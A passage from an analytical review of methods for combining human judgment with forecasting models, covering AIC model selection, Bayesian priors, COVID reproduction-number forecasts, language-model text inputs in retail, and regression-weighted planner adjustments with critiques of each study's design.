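Collopy and Armstrong found that the rules' error was 23% lower than with equal weights when the analysts could specify the causal forces, and about the same when they could not. This suggests that the gain came partly from knowledge of the subject and not just from good statistical rules, although series with an obvious direction may also be easier for such rules to forecast. The 2001 chapter by Armstrong and colleagues reports an error one third lower than with equal weights under ideal conditions, and neither benefit nor harm when those conditions are absent.

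The analysts' descriptions were not completely reliable. When Collopy and Armstrong each coded 36 series independently, they agreed on 89% of the features on average but on only 81% of the causal forces. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a series changed by percentages or by fixed amounts. They had worked together for years, so two strangers might well agree less.

A more serious objection is that a simpler method may do as well. Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, forecast the same 90 series with a single smoothing model that gradually flattens the trend. One year ahead, both methods had a median error of about 3%. Six years ahead, the error was about 12% for the rules and 15% for the smoothing model. Gardner concluded that the rules might be better in the long term and the smoothing model in the short term, but that neither was consistently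 more accurate. Gardner could not test the differences for significance because the errors for individual series were unavailable.

Most firms would reasonably choose one smoothing model over 99 rules. The experts knew, among other things, that trends often fade, and once a model includes this, nobody has to supply it again. The case for rules is strongest for long-range forecasts, where an analyst may have good reason to think a trend will reverse.

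### Choosing among models

Forecasting software often offers several models and lets the user pick one. Automatic selection usually relies on a statistic such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which favours models that fit past data closely and have fewer parameters. But a model can fit the past well and still produce an absurd forecast, which a person might notice on a chart.

In *Judgmental selection of forecasting models*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) tested whether people choose models well. Their 693 participants included 487 students and 90 forecasting practitioners. For each of 32 monthly series with five years of history, participants chose among four versions of exponential smoothing, with or without a trend and with or without seasonality. The researchers then compared the chosen model's forecasts with the actual values for the following 12 months.

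The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two procedures. In "model selection", they looked through the four forecasts and picked one. In "model-build", they ticked one box if they saw a trend and another if they saw a seasonal pattern, and the software displayed the matching model.

| How the forecast was chosen | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5% | 1.104 |
| AIC | 24.6% | 0.971 |
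| One person picks a model | 23.5% | 1.031 |
| One person identifies trend and season | 23.3% | 0.982 |
| Average of AIC's choice and one person's | 22.9% | 0.930 |
| Average of AIC's two best models | 23.1% | 0.921 |
| Average of all four models | 22.0% | 0.985 |
| Five people identify trend and season, votes set the weights | 21.7% | 0.903 |

People did better when they identified the patterns (model-build) than when they picked a model (model selection). By MASE, model-build was about as accurate as AIC, while model selection was less accurate. Both beat AIC on MAPE, but choosing at random did too, so that result is not very impressive.

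People were better than AIC at avoiding the worst of the four models. A model with a trend was best for 44% of the series, but AIC chose one for only 22%, while participants in the model-build group chose one 54% of the time. The participants chose trends too often, which fits the evidence that people find patterns in noise, but their excess was much smaller than AIC's shortfall.

Averaging the forecasts from the model AIC chose and the model a person chose was more accurate than using either alone. Measured by MASE, the average beat AIC's choice for 90% of participants. Averaging the forecasts from AIC's top two models worked about equally well without human judgment, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of judgment than it seems. Weighting the models by five people's votes was more accurate still. If three people chose one model and two chose another, the combined forecast was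 three fifths of the first model's forecast plus two fifths of the second's.

The results for students and practitioners were similar, and differences in individual skill explained very little of the variation in accuracy. This may be because everyone was just reading charts. The researchers didn't tell participants where the data came from, so practitioners could hardly use knowledge of their own products. The experiment is evidence that people can recognise a sensible forecast, but it doesn't show that private information helps them choose a model. The researchers also handpicked the 32 series so that AIC would choose the right model for half of them. Its success rate on all 1,428 monthly series in the source collection was 36%, so Petropoulos and colleagues think their selection probably favoured the algorithm.

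Five people cannot study the charts of a million products, so Petropoulos and colleagues suggest reserving the procedure for products that are both important and hard to forecast. In many firms, these are a small part of the range.

### Prior beliefs and parameter values

A person can also supply a number that the model needs but cannot estimate well from the data, such as the starting value of a trend. In a Bayesian model, the person gives a prior belief, meaning a best guess together with a measure of uncertainty, and the model updates it as data arrive. The procedure is:

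1. Ask for the best guess, m, and its standard deviation, s, before the person looks at the data that the model will use.
2. Calculate the average effect, x, in n past cases, and the standard deviation, σ, of individual effects.
3. Weight m by 1 ÷ s² and x by n ÷ σ², and divide the total by the sum of the two weights.

Suppose a planner who is new to the shop believes that its promotions add 60 units on average. The four past promotions added 25 on average, and individual promotions vary around their true average with a standard deviation of 10. If the planner's uncertainty also has a standard deviation of 10, the planner's belief gets a weight of 0.01 and the past average a weight of 0.04, so the estimated effect is (0.01 × 60 + 0.04 × 25) ÷ 0.05 = 32 units. The forecast for the next promotion is therefore 132. With no past promotions, it would be 160.

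The forecast depends heavily on how sure the planner claims to be. An uncertainty of 20 would give a forecast of 127, and an uncertainty of 5 would give 142.5. An overconfident planner can therefore have too much influence, even though the model is designed to allow for uncertainty. The *Human judgment* chapter describes people's persistent tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, although making them assign probabilities to extreme outcomes shows some promise as a remedy.

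The planner must also form the guess without using the four promotions, because the model would otherwise count them twice.

### Forecasting the reproduction number

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) compared direct forecasts with judgment about a model parameter. They ran a public tournament for 13 weeks from May to August 2021. Participants could forecast weekly cases and deaths directly. They could also forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people one infected person infects), which a model converted into cases and then deaths.

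Using judgment as an input is attractive because people may have views on how a football tournament or the end of restrictions will affect the spread of a disease, but find it hard to adjust for reporting delays in their heads. The arithmetic can also magnify a small mistake. If each infected person infects 1.2 others instead of 1.1, the number of new infections is 42% higher after four rounds.

The table shows the error of forecasts made two weeks ahead, divided by the error of the official European combination of models, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than the combination's. The logarithmic scores measure errors in proportion to the size of the outbreak.

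| Human forecast | Cases | Cases, logarithmic | Deaths | Deaths, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

The two methods performed similarly overall for cases, but using the reproduction number roughly doubled the error for deaths. The same thing happened when Bosse and colleagues compared forecasts that the same person made with both methods, so differences between participants do not explain it.

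The model was probably more to blame than the participants. It held the fatality ratio, the proportion of cases leading to death, at its level from the previous four weeks, while vaccination, the Delta variant and a shift towards younger patients were changing it. Participants could preview the cases their input implied but not the deaths, and they could not change the fatality ratio. Someone who knew that vaccines were preventing deaths could enter a lower number when forecasting deaths directly, but had no way to add that knowledge to the model.

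The comparison for cases may not be a clean test either. With a preview on the screen, participants could keep changing the reproduction number until they liked the case forecast, which amounts to forecasting cases directly. They also started from the model's estimate of the reproduction number, so their input wasn't independent of the model. The sample was small, with 13 direct forecasts and six forecasts of the reproduction number in a typical week, and most people took part only once.

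Even so, according to the study, asking people for a single input prevents them from correcting the rest of the model as well as from meddling with it. Letting them see the final forecast would help them find mistakes in the model, but would bring back some of the temptations of adjusting by hand.

### Written plans as an input

Planners often know things that are easier to describe in a note than to express as a number. Language models make it possible to use these notes in a forecast, and large online retailers have begun to do this.

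*TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A planner can write a note saying that a promotion will build up from day 4 to day 8, run at full strength until day 15 and then tail off, and that demand should follow the same pattern. A language model converts the note into an internal representation, which the forecasting model combines with sales history, campaign schedules, weather forecasts and past page views. The planner doesn't have to estimate how many units the promotion will add, because the system learns from past sales how much such descriptions matter. If the plan changes, the planner can rewrite the note and get a new forecast without retraining the model.

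JD.com ran the system alongside its existing one on 200,000 products from January to September 2026. For daily sales at regional distribution centres, it improved accuracy by 19.44% over an older deep learning model. Without the text, the improvement was 18.02%, so adding the text made the system about 1.2% more accurate. Removing structured data such as campaign schedules and weather forecasts reduced the improvement somewhat more, to 17.34%.

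The 1.2% gain is small, but it is an average over all products and days, and a good note about a major promotion could improve a forecast by much more. The gain may not all have come from planners' knowledge, though. The text also included background on the product and region, and the researchers removed both the text and the part of the network that processed it. A fairer test would keep that part and give it uninformative notes.

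Other systems take their text from existing records, so planners don't have to write anything. In *EventCast* (2026), a language model reads a retailer's promotion calendars and other event records and writes a short summary for each date, which becomes an input to an ordinary forecasting model. The language model can reason about a new kind of promotion that coincides with a holiday, even if the combination has never occurred. A regression on past events would have no data for that case, but the same lack of data makes it hard to check whether the language model's reasoning is right.

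*ReasonCast* (Yang and Gu, 2026), a system from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, adds an AI agent that decides whether text should change the forecast. The agent bases this decision on coming events, the forecast made without text, and that forecast's uncertainty. It always considers the text for holidays and very large sales. Using text selectively is sensible, given the evidence that human planners' small changes to routine forecasts often achieve nothing or do harm.

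The simplest approach is to give a language model the sales history and the written context together and ask for a forecast. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) calls this "direct prompt" and cites several benchmarks on which context improved such forecasts. It requires no training on the firm's own data, so a small shop could use it immediately. But no regression on past sales determines how much weight the written context should get. If the planner writes that the promotion will be "huge", the language model has to convert that word into a number of units, and it may have no information that this planner describes every promotion that way.

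## Letting the model learn how much weight a person's input deserves

A planner who describes every promotion as huge can still be useful if the firm keeps a record of what those promotions went on to sell. Integrative judgment learning puts that record into a regression. The planner supplies an adjustment, D, and the regression determines how much of it goes into the forecast, F:

F = a + b × S + c × D

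As in Theil's correction, the firm fits the coefficients to its past forecasts and outcomes. Brau and colleagues re-estimate all three coefficients every period, so one cycle goes as follows:

1. The planner enters D, or zero if there is nothing to add.
2. The firm puts S and D into the equation with the current coefficients and uses the result as its forecast.
3. The period ends and the firm observes the outcome, A.
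4. The firm adds S, D and A to the record and fits the regression again.

The firm needs to store the D that the planner originally entered. If it stores only the reduced amount that went into the forecast, the regression will give the stored figures roughly full weight, and the forecast will then give too much weight to the planner's next adjustment.

### The shop's next promotion

The model forecast 100 before every promotion, so the shop's data cannot separate a from b. Setting b to 1 solves this, and the regression then only has to fit the amount by which sales exceeded S. The best line through the four promotions puts that amount at 5 units plus half the planner's adjustment. The adjustment for the coming promotion is +60, so the forecast is 100 + 5 + 30 = 135.

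If the shop then sells 150, refitting raises c from 0.50 to 0.71, and another adjustment of +60 would give a forecast of 141. If it sells 120 instead, c falls to 0.29 and the same adjustment would give 129. One promotion can change the weight this much because there are so few promotions in the record. With four observations, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from −0.26 to 1.26, so the data are consistent both with ignoring the planner's figures and with using them in full.

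The shop could also include ordinary weeks, in which the planner made no adjustment. Suppose there are 48 of them and the model was exactly right every time. Both D and the model's error are then zero in those weeks, which pulls the line towards the origin. The fixed 5 units shrink almost to zero, c rises to 0.61, and the forecast becomes about 137. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from weeks that contain no information about promotions.

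### Asking only whether an event is coming

Human-guided learning replaces the size of the adjustment with a flag, X, which is 1 if the planner expects a special event and 0 otherwise:

F = a + b × S + c × X

Now c is the average effect of a flagged event, in units. At the shop that average is 25, so the forecast for the next promotion is 125. Adding the quiet weeks does not change this, because the regression compares the average error in flagged weeks with the average error in the others.

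The flag leaves out the planner's view that the coming promotion will be bigger than usual. To see how much this matters, we can forecast the third and fourth promotions, each from only the promotions before it. The rule that uses the size of the adjustment would have missed the third by 10 units and forecast the fourth exactly. The rule that uses the flag would have missed them by 2.5 and 13. Both would have been much better than the planner's own forecasts, which missed by 20 and 25, but two promotions are too few to show which rule is better.

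Whether to use the sizes of the planner's adjustments or only a flag for event weeks depends on how well the planner can tell big events from small ones. Let r be the correlation between the planner's adjustments and the true effects of events, and n the number of past events. If the adjustments and effects are both normally distributed and the firm fits the regression to event weeks alone, using the sizes gives a lower expected squared error than the flag when r² is greater than 1 ÷ (n − 2). With six past events, r has to exceed 0.5, but with 27 it only has to exceed 0.2. A firm with a short record and an erratic planner is therefore better off with the flag. The case for asking for sizes grows stronger as the record gets longer, provided the sizes contain some information.

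Quiet weeks complicate this, because they force the line for D through a point near zero. Suppose every promotion adds exactly 25 units, but the planner says +20 half the time and +60 the other half, for no good reason. With many quiet weeks in the data, c comes out at about 0.5, so the forecast effect is 10 or 30 units when it should always be 25. The flag estimates the effect correctly at 25, and it would remain better however long the record became.

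A firm can avoid the problem by including both D and the flag in the regression, which gives event weeks their own line. At the shop, this brings the forecast back to 135 even with the quiet weeks included, but the firm has to estimate one more coefficient.

### Strength and weight

Both methods rely on the distinction between how large an effect the evidence suggests and how far to trust that evidence. Brau and colleagues call these the strength and the weight of the evidence, and credit the idea to Griffin and Tversky and to Massey and Wu. *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* reprints their example of a coin that may be biased. Four heads in five flips is a stronger pattern than 33 heads in 60, but it has less weight because it comes from fewer flips.

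People could easily misjudge which of two samples is stronger evidence. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by 60 to 40, and both are equally likely beforehand. Four heads in five flips make a bias towards heads 3.4 times as likely as a bias towards tails. Thirty-three heads in 60 flips make it 11 times as likely, although 55% heads looks far less impressive than 80%.

Brau and colleagues think that people are good at noticing special events, and better at sensing an event's size than at judging the reliability of the news. Integrative judgment learning therefore asks the planner to estimate the size and uses regression to determine how much weight that estimate gets. Human-guided learning also estimates the size from past events, on the assumption that a model with enough examples will do this better than a person.

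The earlier evidence that pharmaceutical experts put too much weight on their own adjustments fits this reasoning. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that experts overweighted their adjustments more at the forecast horizon that mattered most to managers. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* found that the forecasts that deserved the most weight came from experts who departed only modestly from the model.

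But a regression with one coefficient estimates an average reliability for everything the planner has entered, so it gives reliable and unreliable news the same weight. Suppose half of a planner's adjustments are rumours of a 100-unit order, which come true one time in ten, and the other half are signed orders for 10 units. The right weights are 0.1 for the rumours and 1 for the signed orders. With plenty of quiet weeks in the data, a single regression gives every adjustment a weight of about 0.11, so a signed order for 10 units adds only about one unit to the forecast.

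The remedy is to estimate separate weights for different kinds of news. In their field study, Brau and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each reason that planners gave for adjusting, such as weather or a discount. The earlier four-company study had estimated different weights for upward and downward adjustments, which was sensible because the downward ones were much more reliable. But each split leaves fewer past cases for each regression, so a firm can't divide its adjustments very finely.

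### A test on magazine sales

Early evidence on adding past judgment to forecasting models was discouraging. In *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, Franses and Legerstee (2013) added experts' past knowledge to sales models as extra variables. On average, they found no sign that the experts knew about something the models systematically left out, but the extra variables could help when the model performed poorly.

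*Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting systems* (Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden, 2017) tested this idea at an international magazine publisher, where special issues gave the experts more opportunity to help. The details below come from an earlier version of the study, a chapter of De Baets's doctoral thesis, *Allowing for promotion effects in forecasting* (2016).

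The publisher's software forecast the sales of each magazine at each of 5,902 outlets and added the results together. An expert could then change the total. The study compared two ways of using the expert's figure:

- As a restriction. The company scaled every outlet's forecast up or down by the same percentage until the total matched the expert's. This was its existing practice, and amounts to ordinary judgmental adjustment.
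- As a predictor. The expert's total became a variable in the forecasting equation for each outlet, alongside the outlet's own past sales. Its coefficient could differ between outlets. If the expert was reacting to the weather, for example, the adjustment might matter more in a tourist resort than in a village.

The data covered 16 months and 1,223 forecasts of total sales, 850 for regular issues and 373 for products the company called exceptional, which came with an extra such as a DVD or a second magazine. The table shows the MAPE. The model's figures for the two groups are calculated from the improvements that De Baets reports.

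| Products | Model alone | Expert's figure as a restriction | Expert's figure as a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 13.9% | 26.3% | 11.0% |
| Exceptional | 50.4% | 26.0% | 46.7% |
| All | 25.0% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

Overall, using the expert's figure as a predictor was the most accurate method. (Another table in the thesis gives 22.5% for this method, but 21.9% is the value consistent with the results for the two product groups.) On average, the experts' own forecasts did not differ significantly from the model's.

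For exceptional products, however, the experts nearly halved the model's error, and the learned weight lost most of that gain. The company knew in advance which products were exceptional, so it could have used the expert's figure in full for those and as a predictor for the rest. Based on the table, this would have produced a MAPE of 15.6%, far better than any of the three methods. This is not quite a fair test, since the rule comes from looking at the results, but the gap is large.

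A likely explanation is that most of the record came from regular issues, where the experts' changes made the forecasts less accurate, so the regression gave their input little weight. The experts changed 98% of all forecasts, typically by about 12%. When their figures were used as a predictor, the typical change was less than 1%. This removed the damage from their upward adjustments, which had increased the error by 20 percentage points, but also most of the benefit of their downward ones. Baecke and colleagues likewise conclude in the published article that the predictor method improved accuracy in every situation they examined, but limited the gains where the experts had already been helping.

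De Baets also calculated profits as a percentage of what the company would have earned with perfect forecasts. The model alone achieved 82.0%, the restriction 77.2% and the predictor 82.8%. The restriction may have done poorly partly because it scaled every outlet equally, which can send copies to the wrong places even when the total is right.

It is also unclear how much of the predictor's advantage came from judgment. The expert started from the model's total for all 5,902 outlets, so the expert's figure brought information about sales at other outlets into each outlet's equation. A better comparison would have used the unadjusted total in the same equation. If that had reduced the error by nearly as much, the experts' adjustments would have added little.

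### A follow-up with 1.9 million forecasts

The same question arises with a later algorithm in the 2025 patent application, which extends human-guided learning. In the notation used here, its equation is:

F = a + b × S + c × X + d × (last week's X) + e × (last week's sales) + f × P

P is a "performance metric" meant to let the algorithm learn from its past accuracy. The researchers tested the equation on a multinational retailer's data from February 2020 to August 2021. The data contained 1,932,205 weekly forecasts for 121 products in 1,590 stores, and planners had adjusted 577,079 of them. For each product in each store, the researchers fitted the equation to the first 20 weeks, forecast the next week, then added that week to the data and refitted the equation.

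| Forecast | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning system alone | 53.3% |
| After the planners' adjustments | 54.3% |
| New algorithm | 42.9% |

The algorithm's error was 19.7% lower than that of the machine forecasts and 21.1% lower than that of the forecasts the planners had adjusted. The planners' adjustments therefore made the machine forecasts slightly worse on average. If the planners adjusted about 30% of forecasts in the test weeks, as they did overall, they added roughly three percentage points to the average error of the forecasts they changed.

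These are large gains on a large dataset, but much of the equation doesn't involve the planners. Even without a flag, a regression can correct a machine forecast that is regularly too high or too low in a particular store. Last week's sales also add important information. In a regression on all the test data, their coefficient was 0.43, slightly higher than the machine forecast's 0.41.

Last week's sales may also have given the algorithm an unfair advantage. The retailer appears to be the one in the 2023 field study, which introduced its machine-learning system in the same month and prepared its forecasts weeks in advance. If so, the algorithm used sales figures that did not yet exist when the machine-learning system and the planners made their forecasts. A firm that orders stock several weeks ahead would not have those figures in time either.

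The performance metric, P, is puzzling because it is calculated entirely from quantities already in the equation. It equals this week's sales forecast, made with a version of the equation that omits P, minus last week's sales. If the coefficients of that version never changed, P would be an exact combination of the other variables, and a regression could not estimate a separate coefficient for it. Refitting every week prevents exact duplication, but P still adds no new observations. The printed formula may be a mistake for last week's forecast minus last week's sales, which would measure past accuracy. P seems to have mattered little, since its coefficient was −0.03 and only marginally significant.

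The flags did contain some information. With the other variables held constant, a flag was associated with an increase of 1.4 units in sales, with a standard error of 0.06. But in a regression with 1.3 million observations, even a variable that barely improves the forecasts can be highly statistically significant. To measure the planners' contribution, the researchers would need to run the same equation without the current and previous flags and compare the errors. The application doesn't report this comparison, so the planners could account for a good part of the 19.7% or almost none of it.

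Another limitation is that the flag equals 1 whether the planner raised or lowered the forecast. If a planner has usually flagged promotions at a store and then flags an upcoming road closure outside it, the model will raise the forecast instead of lowering it. Separate flags for increases and decreases would fix this but add one more coefficient to the model.

### What the record has to contain

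All these methods rely on events of the same kind happening repeatedly. The patent application also includes interviews with 21 managers at 13 firms, one of whom, a chief executive, wanted a way for people to give the model information about events such as the blockage of the Suez Canal. A regression helps little there because the firm has no record of earlier blockages. Human-guided learning has no learned effect to apply to a new kind of flag. Integrative judgment learning can at least use the planner's estimate, with a weight learned from other events, but a planner who overestimates the effect of promotions by half may not overestimate the effect of a canal closure by the same proportion.

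The planner's reporting must also stay fairly stable. If the planner stops exaggerating, the old weight will keep shrinking adjustments that are now right, as Theil's correction would. Flags avoid this problem, but what people choose to flag can change. If a new planner also flags four minor window displays that add 5 units each, the average effect falls from 25 units to 15, and the forecast for the next real promotion falls with it. Planners may also deliberately change what they report once they know a formula will alter it.

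Changing the model causes similar trouble. If the shop buys software that already allows for promotions, S may rise to 125 in promotion weeks. The old coefficients reflect what the planner added to a forecast of 100, so applying them to the new forecast would count part of the promotion twice. The shop would have to run the new model on past data and estimate how much the planner's figures would have added to it.

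Finally, the firm needs enough history to estimate the flags' coefficients well. Errors in those estimates can make forecasts less accurate even when the true coefficients are zero. The application is therefore too optimistic in predicting that when the planner's information is useless or the record is short, the regression will learn to ignore the flags and the new algorithm will not reduce accuracy. As a rough guide, if the variables are normally distributed and the relationships are stable, estimating an intercept and five other coefficients from 20 weeks of data raises the expected squared error by about 45% compared with knowing them exactly. With a year of data, the increase is about 13%.

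The number of weeks can overstate how much the firm knows about events. Planners at the retailer adjusted about 30% of forecasts, so 20 weeks would include six flags on average, but some products in some stores must have had far fewer. With only one past flag, the estimated effect of an event depends entirely on what happened that week. A retailer could get much more data by estimating one effect for many similar stores, as long as a promotion has about the same effect in each of them.

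## What happened when methods were compared on the same forecasts

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of one method at a time, against the model or the person alone. A method can do well in such a test just because the planners were well informed or the model was poor. To rank the methods, researchers have to try several of them on the same task.

Brau and colleagues compared the methods in a laboratory and some of them at a large retailer. Letting the model learn from past judgments performed best in both settings. *Expertise, credibility of system forecasts and integration methods in judgmental demand forecasting* (Alvarado-Valencia, Barrero and colleagues, 2017) compared three methods in four companies, and ordinary adjustment performed best. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

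### Six methods in the laboratory

*Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* reprints the details of the laboratory experiment, in which 353 students at an American university forecast demand for 30 periods. Demand started at about 100 units, rose by 5 each period and varied randomly by up to 3. In some periods a special event added 35 to 47 units, 41 on average. Before each event, participants received a message announcing it and showing how likely each possible increase was. The computer system forecast the trend perfectly but had no information about the events.

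Each participant worked under one method. In the adjustment group, people saw the system's forecast and then gave the final forecast. For correction and averaging, people forecast total demand without seeing the system's forecast. For judgment as a model input, they estimated only the change in demand, and the computer added their full estimate to the system's forecast, which they had not seen. Integrative judgment learning used the same kind of estimate but weighted it by regression. Human-guided learning used only whether the person had signalled an event.

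The researchers left out the first ten forecasts to give people and regressions time to learn. Of the remaining 20 periods, they scored only the ten with events.

| Method | Participants | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative judgment learning | 61 | 0.31 | 4.1% |
| Human-guided learning | 69 | 0.31 | 4.2% |
| Judgmental adjustment | 46 | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| Forecast combination | 48 | 0.43 | 5.7% |
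| Judgment as a model input | 58 | 0.49 | 6.4% |
| Quantitative correction | 71 | 0.56 | 6.9% |

Brau and colleagues predicted that judgment as a model input would be the best of the four older methods, that integrative judgment learning would beat all four, and that human-guided learning would do better still. Only the second prediction held, and the two learning methods were practically tied.

Their advantage over adjustment is less certain than their advantage over the other methods. In the statistical analysis, the error from adjustment was an estimated 22% higher than the error from integrative judgment learning, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 43%.

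The article is inconsistent about the accuracy of the four older methods. When explaining the design of a second experiment, it says that they did not differ significantly. But in its analysis, adjustment had a 23% lower error than judgment as a model input, a difference significant at the 1% level. The discussion also says that judgment as a model input was less accurate than the other three, although correction had a higher average error.

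### How the set-up affected the ranking

The system in this experiment was easy to improve on. Demand in the scored periods averaged about 290 units, and the system's forecasts were always about 41 units too low, an error of roughly 14%. Any sensible use of the messages would reduce this error, so the improvement from all six methods is little evidence of how they would perform at firms where planners have to find out about events themselves.

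Adding 41 to the system's forecast before every event would have done far better than the best method. The average error would have been less than 4 units, or about 1.3%, compared with about 12 units for the learning methods. Human-guided learning should have come close to this simple rule, because a regression can quickly learn that events add about 41 units. It probably fell short because the researchers counted any nonzero adjustment as an event flag. If a participant also entered a small change in an ordinary period, the regression treated that period as an event and learned too small an effect.

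Averaging was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Equal weights do badly when only the person knows about a large event, and every scored period had such an event. Even if a participant had forecast demand exactly right, the average would have been about 20 units too low.

Correction came last, but it was the only method that didn't use the system's perfect trend, and the version used was the simple subtraction rather than Theil's full regression. Its ranking is therefore poor evidence against statistical correction in general. The published comparison also omits the accuracy of the uncorrected forecasts, so it doesn't show whether correction made people's forecasts more accurate.

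The experiment scored only event periods, which left out one of the main risks of using judgment. Large studies of adjustment found that company planners often make small changes that do more harm than good. A participant who raised every forecast by 41 units, event or not, would have scored very well, but a firm using those forecasts would have had far too much stock in every ordinary week.

The fairest comparison is between integrative judgment learning and judgment as a model input, because both used people's estimates of the change in demand. The main difference was whether those estimates were used in full or weighted by a regression. The regression reduced MASE from 0.49 to 0.31, which is good evidence that the estimates contained useful information but were systematically off. However, a regression can learn to correct such errors more easily from a laboratory series, where half the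 later periods have similar events, than from a product with two promotions a year.

### A noisier version

Demand in the first experiment was much steadier than real sales usually are. Its standard deviation was 13% of its average, compared with 48% to 150% for product categories at the retailer. Brau and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 students, in which the standard deviation was 102% of the average. Demand had no trend and varied between 10 and 30 units in ordinary periods. Events added between 35 and 95 units.

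All 95 participants adjusted the system's forecast. The researchers then calculated what the two learning methods would have produced from the same adjustments.

| Method | MASE | MAPE | Symmetric MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | 0.89 | 50% | 74% |
| Human-guided learning | 0.60 | 32% | 40% |
| Integrative judgment learning | 0.47 | 30% | 27% |

Symmetric MAPE divides each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, so it gives more weight to forecasts that are too low. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 50 and 150 both have an ordinary percentage error of 50%, but their symmetric errors are 67% and 40%. The adjusters' symmetric errors of 50% and 74% therefore mean that their forecasts were usually much too low. They knew that a large event was coming but stayed too close to the system's forecast.

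This may explain much of the success of integrative judgment learning, because its regression could give these overly small adjustments a weight well above 1. At the four companies studied by Fildes and colleagues, by contrast, the best weight for upward adjustments was less than half. A learned weight can correct adjustments that are too small or too large, but a fixed weight can't correct both.

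The same two percentages help explain why human-guided learning did worse. If people had flagged only real events, the method would soon have forecast about 85 units before every event, giving an ordinary error of about 23% and a symmetric error of about 22%. The reported errors of 32% and 40% suggest that its forecasts were too low, as expected if people also made adjustments in ordinary periods. The size of the adjustment still distinguished a real event from a small change, but the flag did not. If this is right, the experiment is evidence against turning every adjustment into a flag, but not strong evidence against asking planners for one.

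A constant forecast that ignored the messages would have been almost as accurate as human-guided learning. Demand averaged about 52 units across ordinary and event periods in the later part of the experiment. Forecasting 52 every time would have given a MAPE of about 35% in the scored periods, much better than the adjusters' 50%.

The system may also have been biased. If the researchers kept their original formula, the system forecast 10 units in every period, while ordinary demand averaged 20. The regressions could correct this bias automatically, but the adjusters had to notice it themselves.

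### The retailer's forecasts

The field study used forecasts from a large retailer between February and September 2020. The firm had just introduced a machine-learning system that used data such as promotions, stock levels and seasonality. Every week, planners reviewed the system's forecasts for each product in each store and gave a reason whenever they changed one.

Brau and colleagues used the first ten weeks to fit their regressions, one for each of ten reasons, and compared the results over 73,121 combinations of product and store.

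| Forecast | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning system | 1.02 | 60.1% |
| After planners' adjustments | 1.04 | 60.8% |
| Integrative judgment learning | 0.96 | 58.6% |
| Human-guided learning | 0.96 | 58.2% |

The planners' adjustments made the system's forecasts slightly less accurate, while both learning methods reduced the system's MASE by about 6%. This gain is modest but useful for a firm with so many forecasts. The best reduction in absolute percentage error was 1.9 percentage points relative to the system alone. The article's figure of about three points is rounded up from 2.6 and is relative to the adjusted forecasts.

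The average gain in these data is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was measured across so many product-store combinations. Whether it would hold in other years is less certain, because each combination contributed only about 11 scored weeks, judging by the totals. All of those weeks fell in the first months of the pandemic, when the same disruptions affected many products and stores at once.

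Human-guided learning did better than integrative judgment learning for the two most common reasons for adjusting, discounted prices and phantom inventory (stock that appears in the records but is not in the store). Brau and colleagues suggest that human-guided learning needs plenty of past adjustments. But a longer record should favour using the sizes of the adjustments if those sizes contain much information. Perhaps the planners could tell that a discount mattered but had little idea which discounts would matter most. The difference could also be luck, since the methods were compared on ten reasons and the p-values for these two were 0.05 and 0.02.

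All these results come from adjustments that the planners expected to be applied in full. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how planners would behave under a learning method.

Timing is also a problem here, as it was in the follow-up with 1.9 million forecasts. If the researchers updated their regressions every week, as they did in the laboratory, they used sales that the firm could not yet have known. This could have improved the regressions' forecasts considerably while the pandemic was changing demand quickly.

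### The missing comparison

The regression in integrative judgment learning weights the planner's adjustments. It can also correct system forecasts that are regularly too high or too low, without the planner's input.

To find out how much the planners contributed, the researchers needed to fit a regression that left them out:

F = a + b × S

This is a recalibration of the model's forecast. If it were fitted to the same weeks and updated in the same way, it would be the right benchmark for both learning methods. If it also scored 0.96, the planners' input would have added nothing to average accuracy. If it scored 1.02, the whole gain would have come from using their input better. The field study compares the learning methods only with the raw system and the adjusted forecasts, so its results don't show where the gain came from. The follow-up also lacks the recalibrated benchmark.

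Recalibration probably explains a good part of the gain. According to the study's breakdown by reason, planners changed only about 9% of forecasts. If the learning methods had improved only those forecasts, the MASE for that group would have had to fall by about 0.67 to lower the overall average by 0.06, a large drop given that the system's average MASE was only 1.02. This is possible, since event weeks may have had unusually large errors, but it is more likely that the regressions also improved forecasts the planners hadn't changed.

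Ten weeks of training data would also contain, on average, fewer than one adjustment per product-store pair. If the researchers fitted the regressions separately to each pair, as they did in the follow-up, many pairs had no past adjustments to learn from. For those pairs, the methods could initially do little except recalibrate the system's forecasts.

The 9% itself is uncertain, because the ten counts of adjustments are all multiples of nine, which would almost never happen by chance. The breakdown therefore seems to include the same adjustments several times, and the real number is probably well below its total of 361,368.

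Other research shows that recalibration can improve forecasts even when nobody adds new judgment. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) corrected averages of professional economists' forecasts using the predictable part of their errors. A simple correction with a coefficient of about 0.5 often improved accuracy materially. These forecasts are quite different from a retailer's, but here too, past errors contained useful information.

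These results don't show that the retailer's planners knew nothing. A firm choosing between the old process and a learning method can rely on the 6% gain, subject to the timing problem. But a firm deciding whether to keep paying planners to review forecasts needs the missing comparison.

### Four companies where adjustment won

Alvarado-Valencia and colleagues worked with 31 experts from a chemical company, a technology company, a food and drinks company and an office-products retailer. The experts made 538 monthly forecasts for 17 products. An automatic exponential smoothing model produced the system's forecasts.

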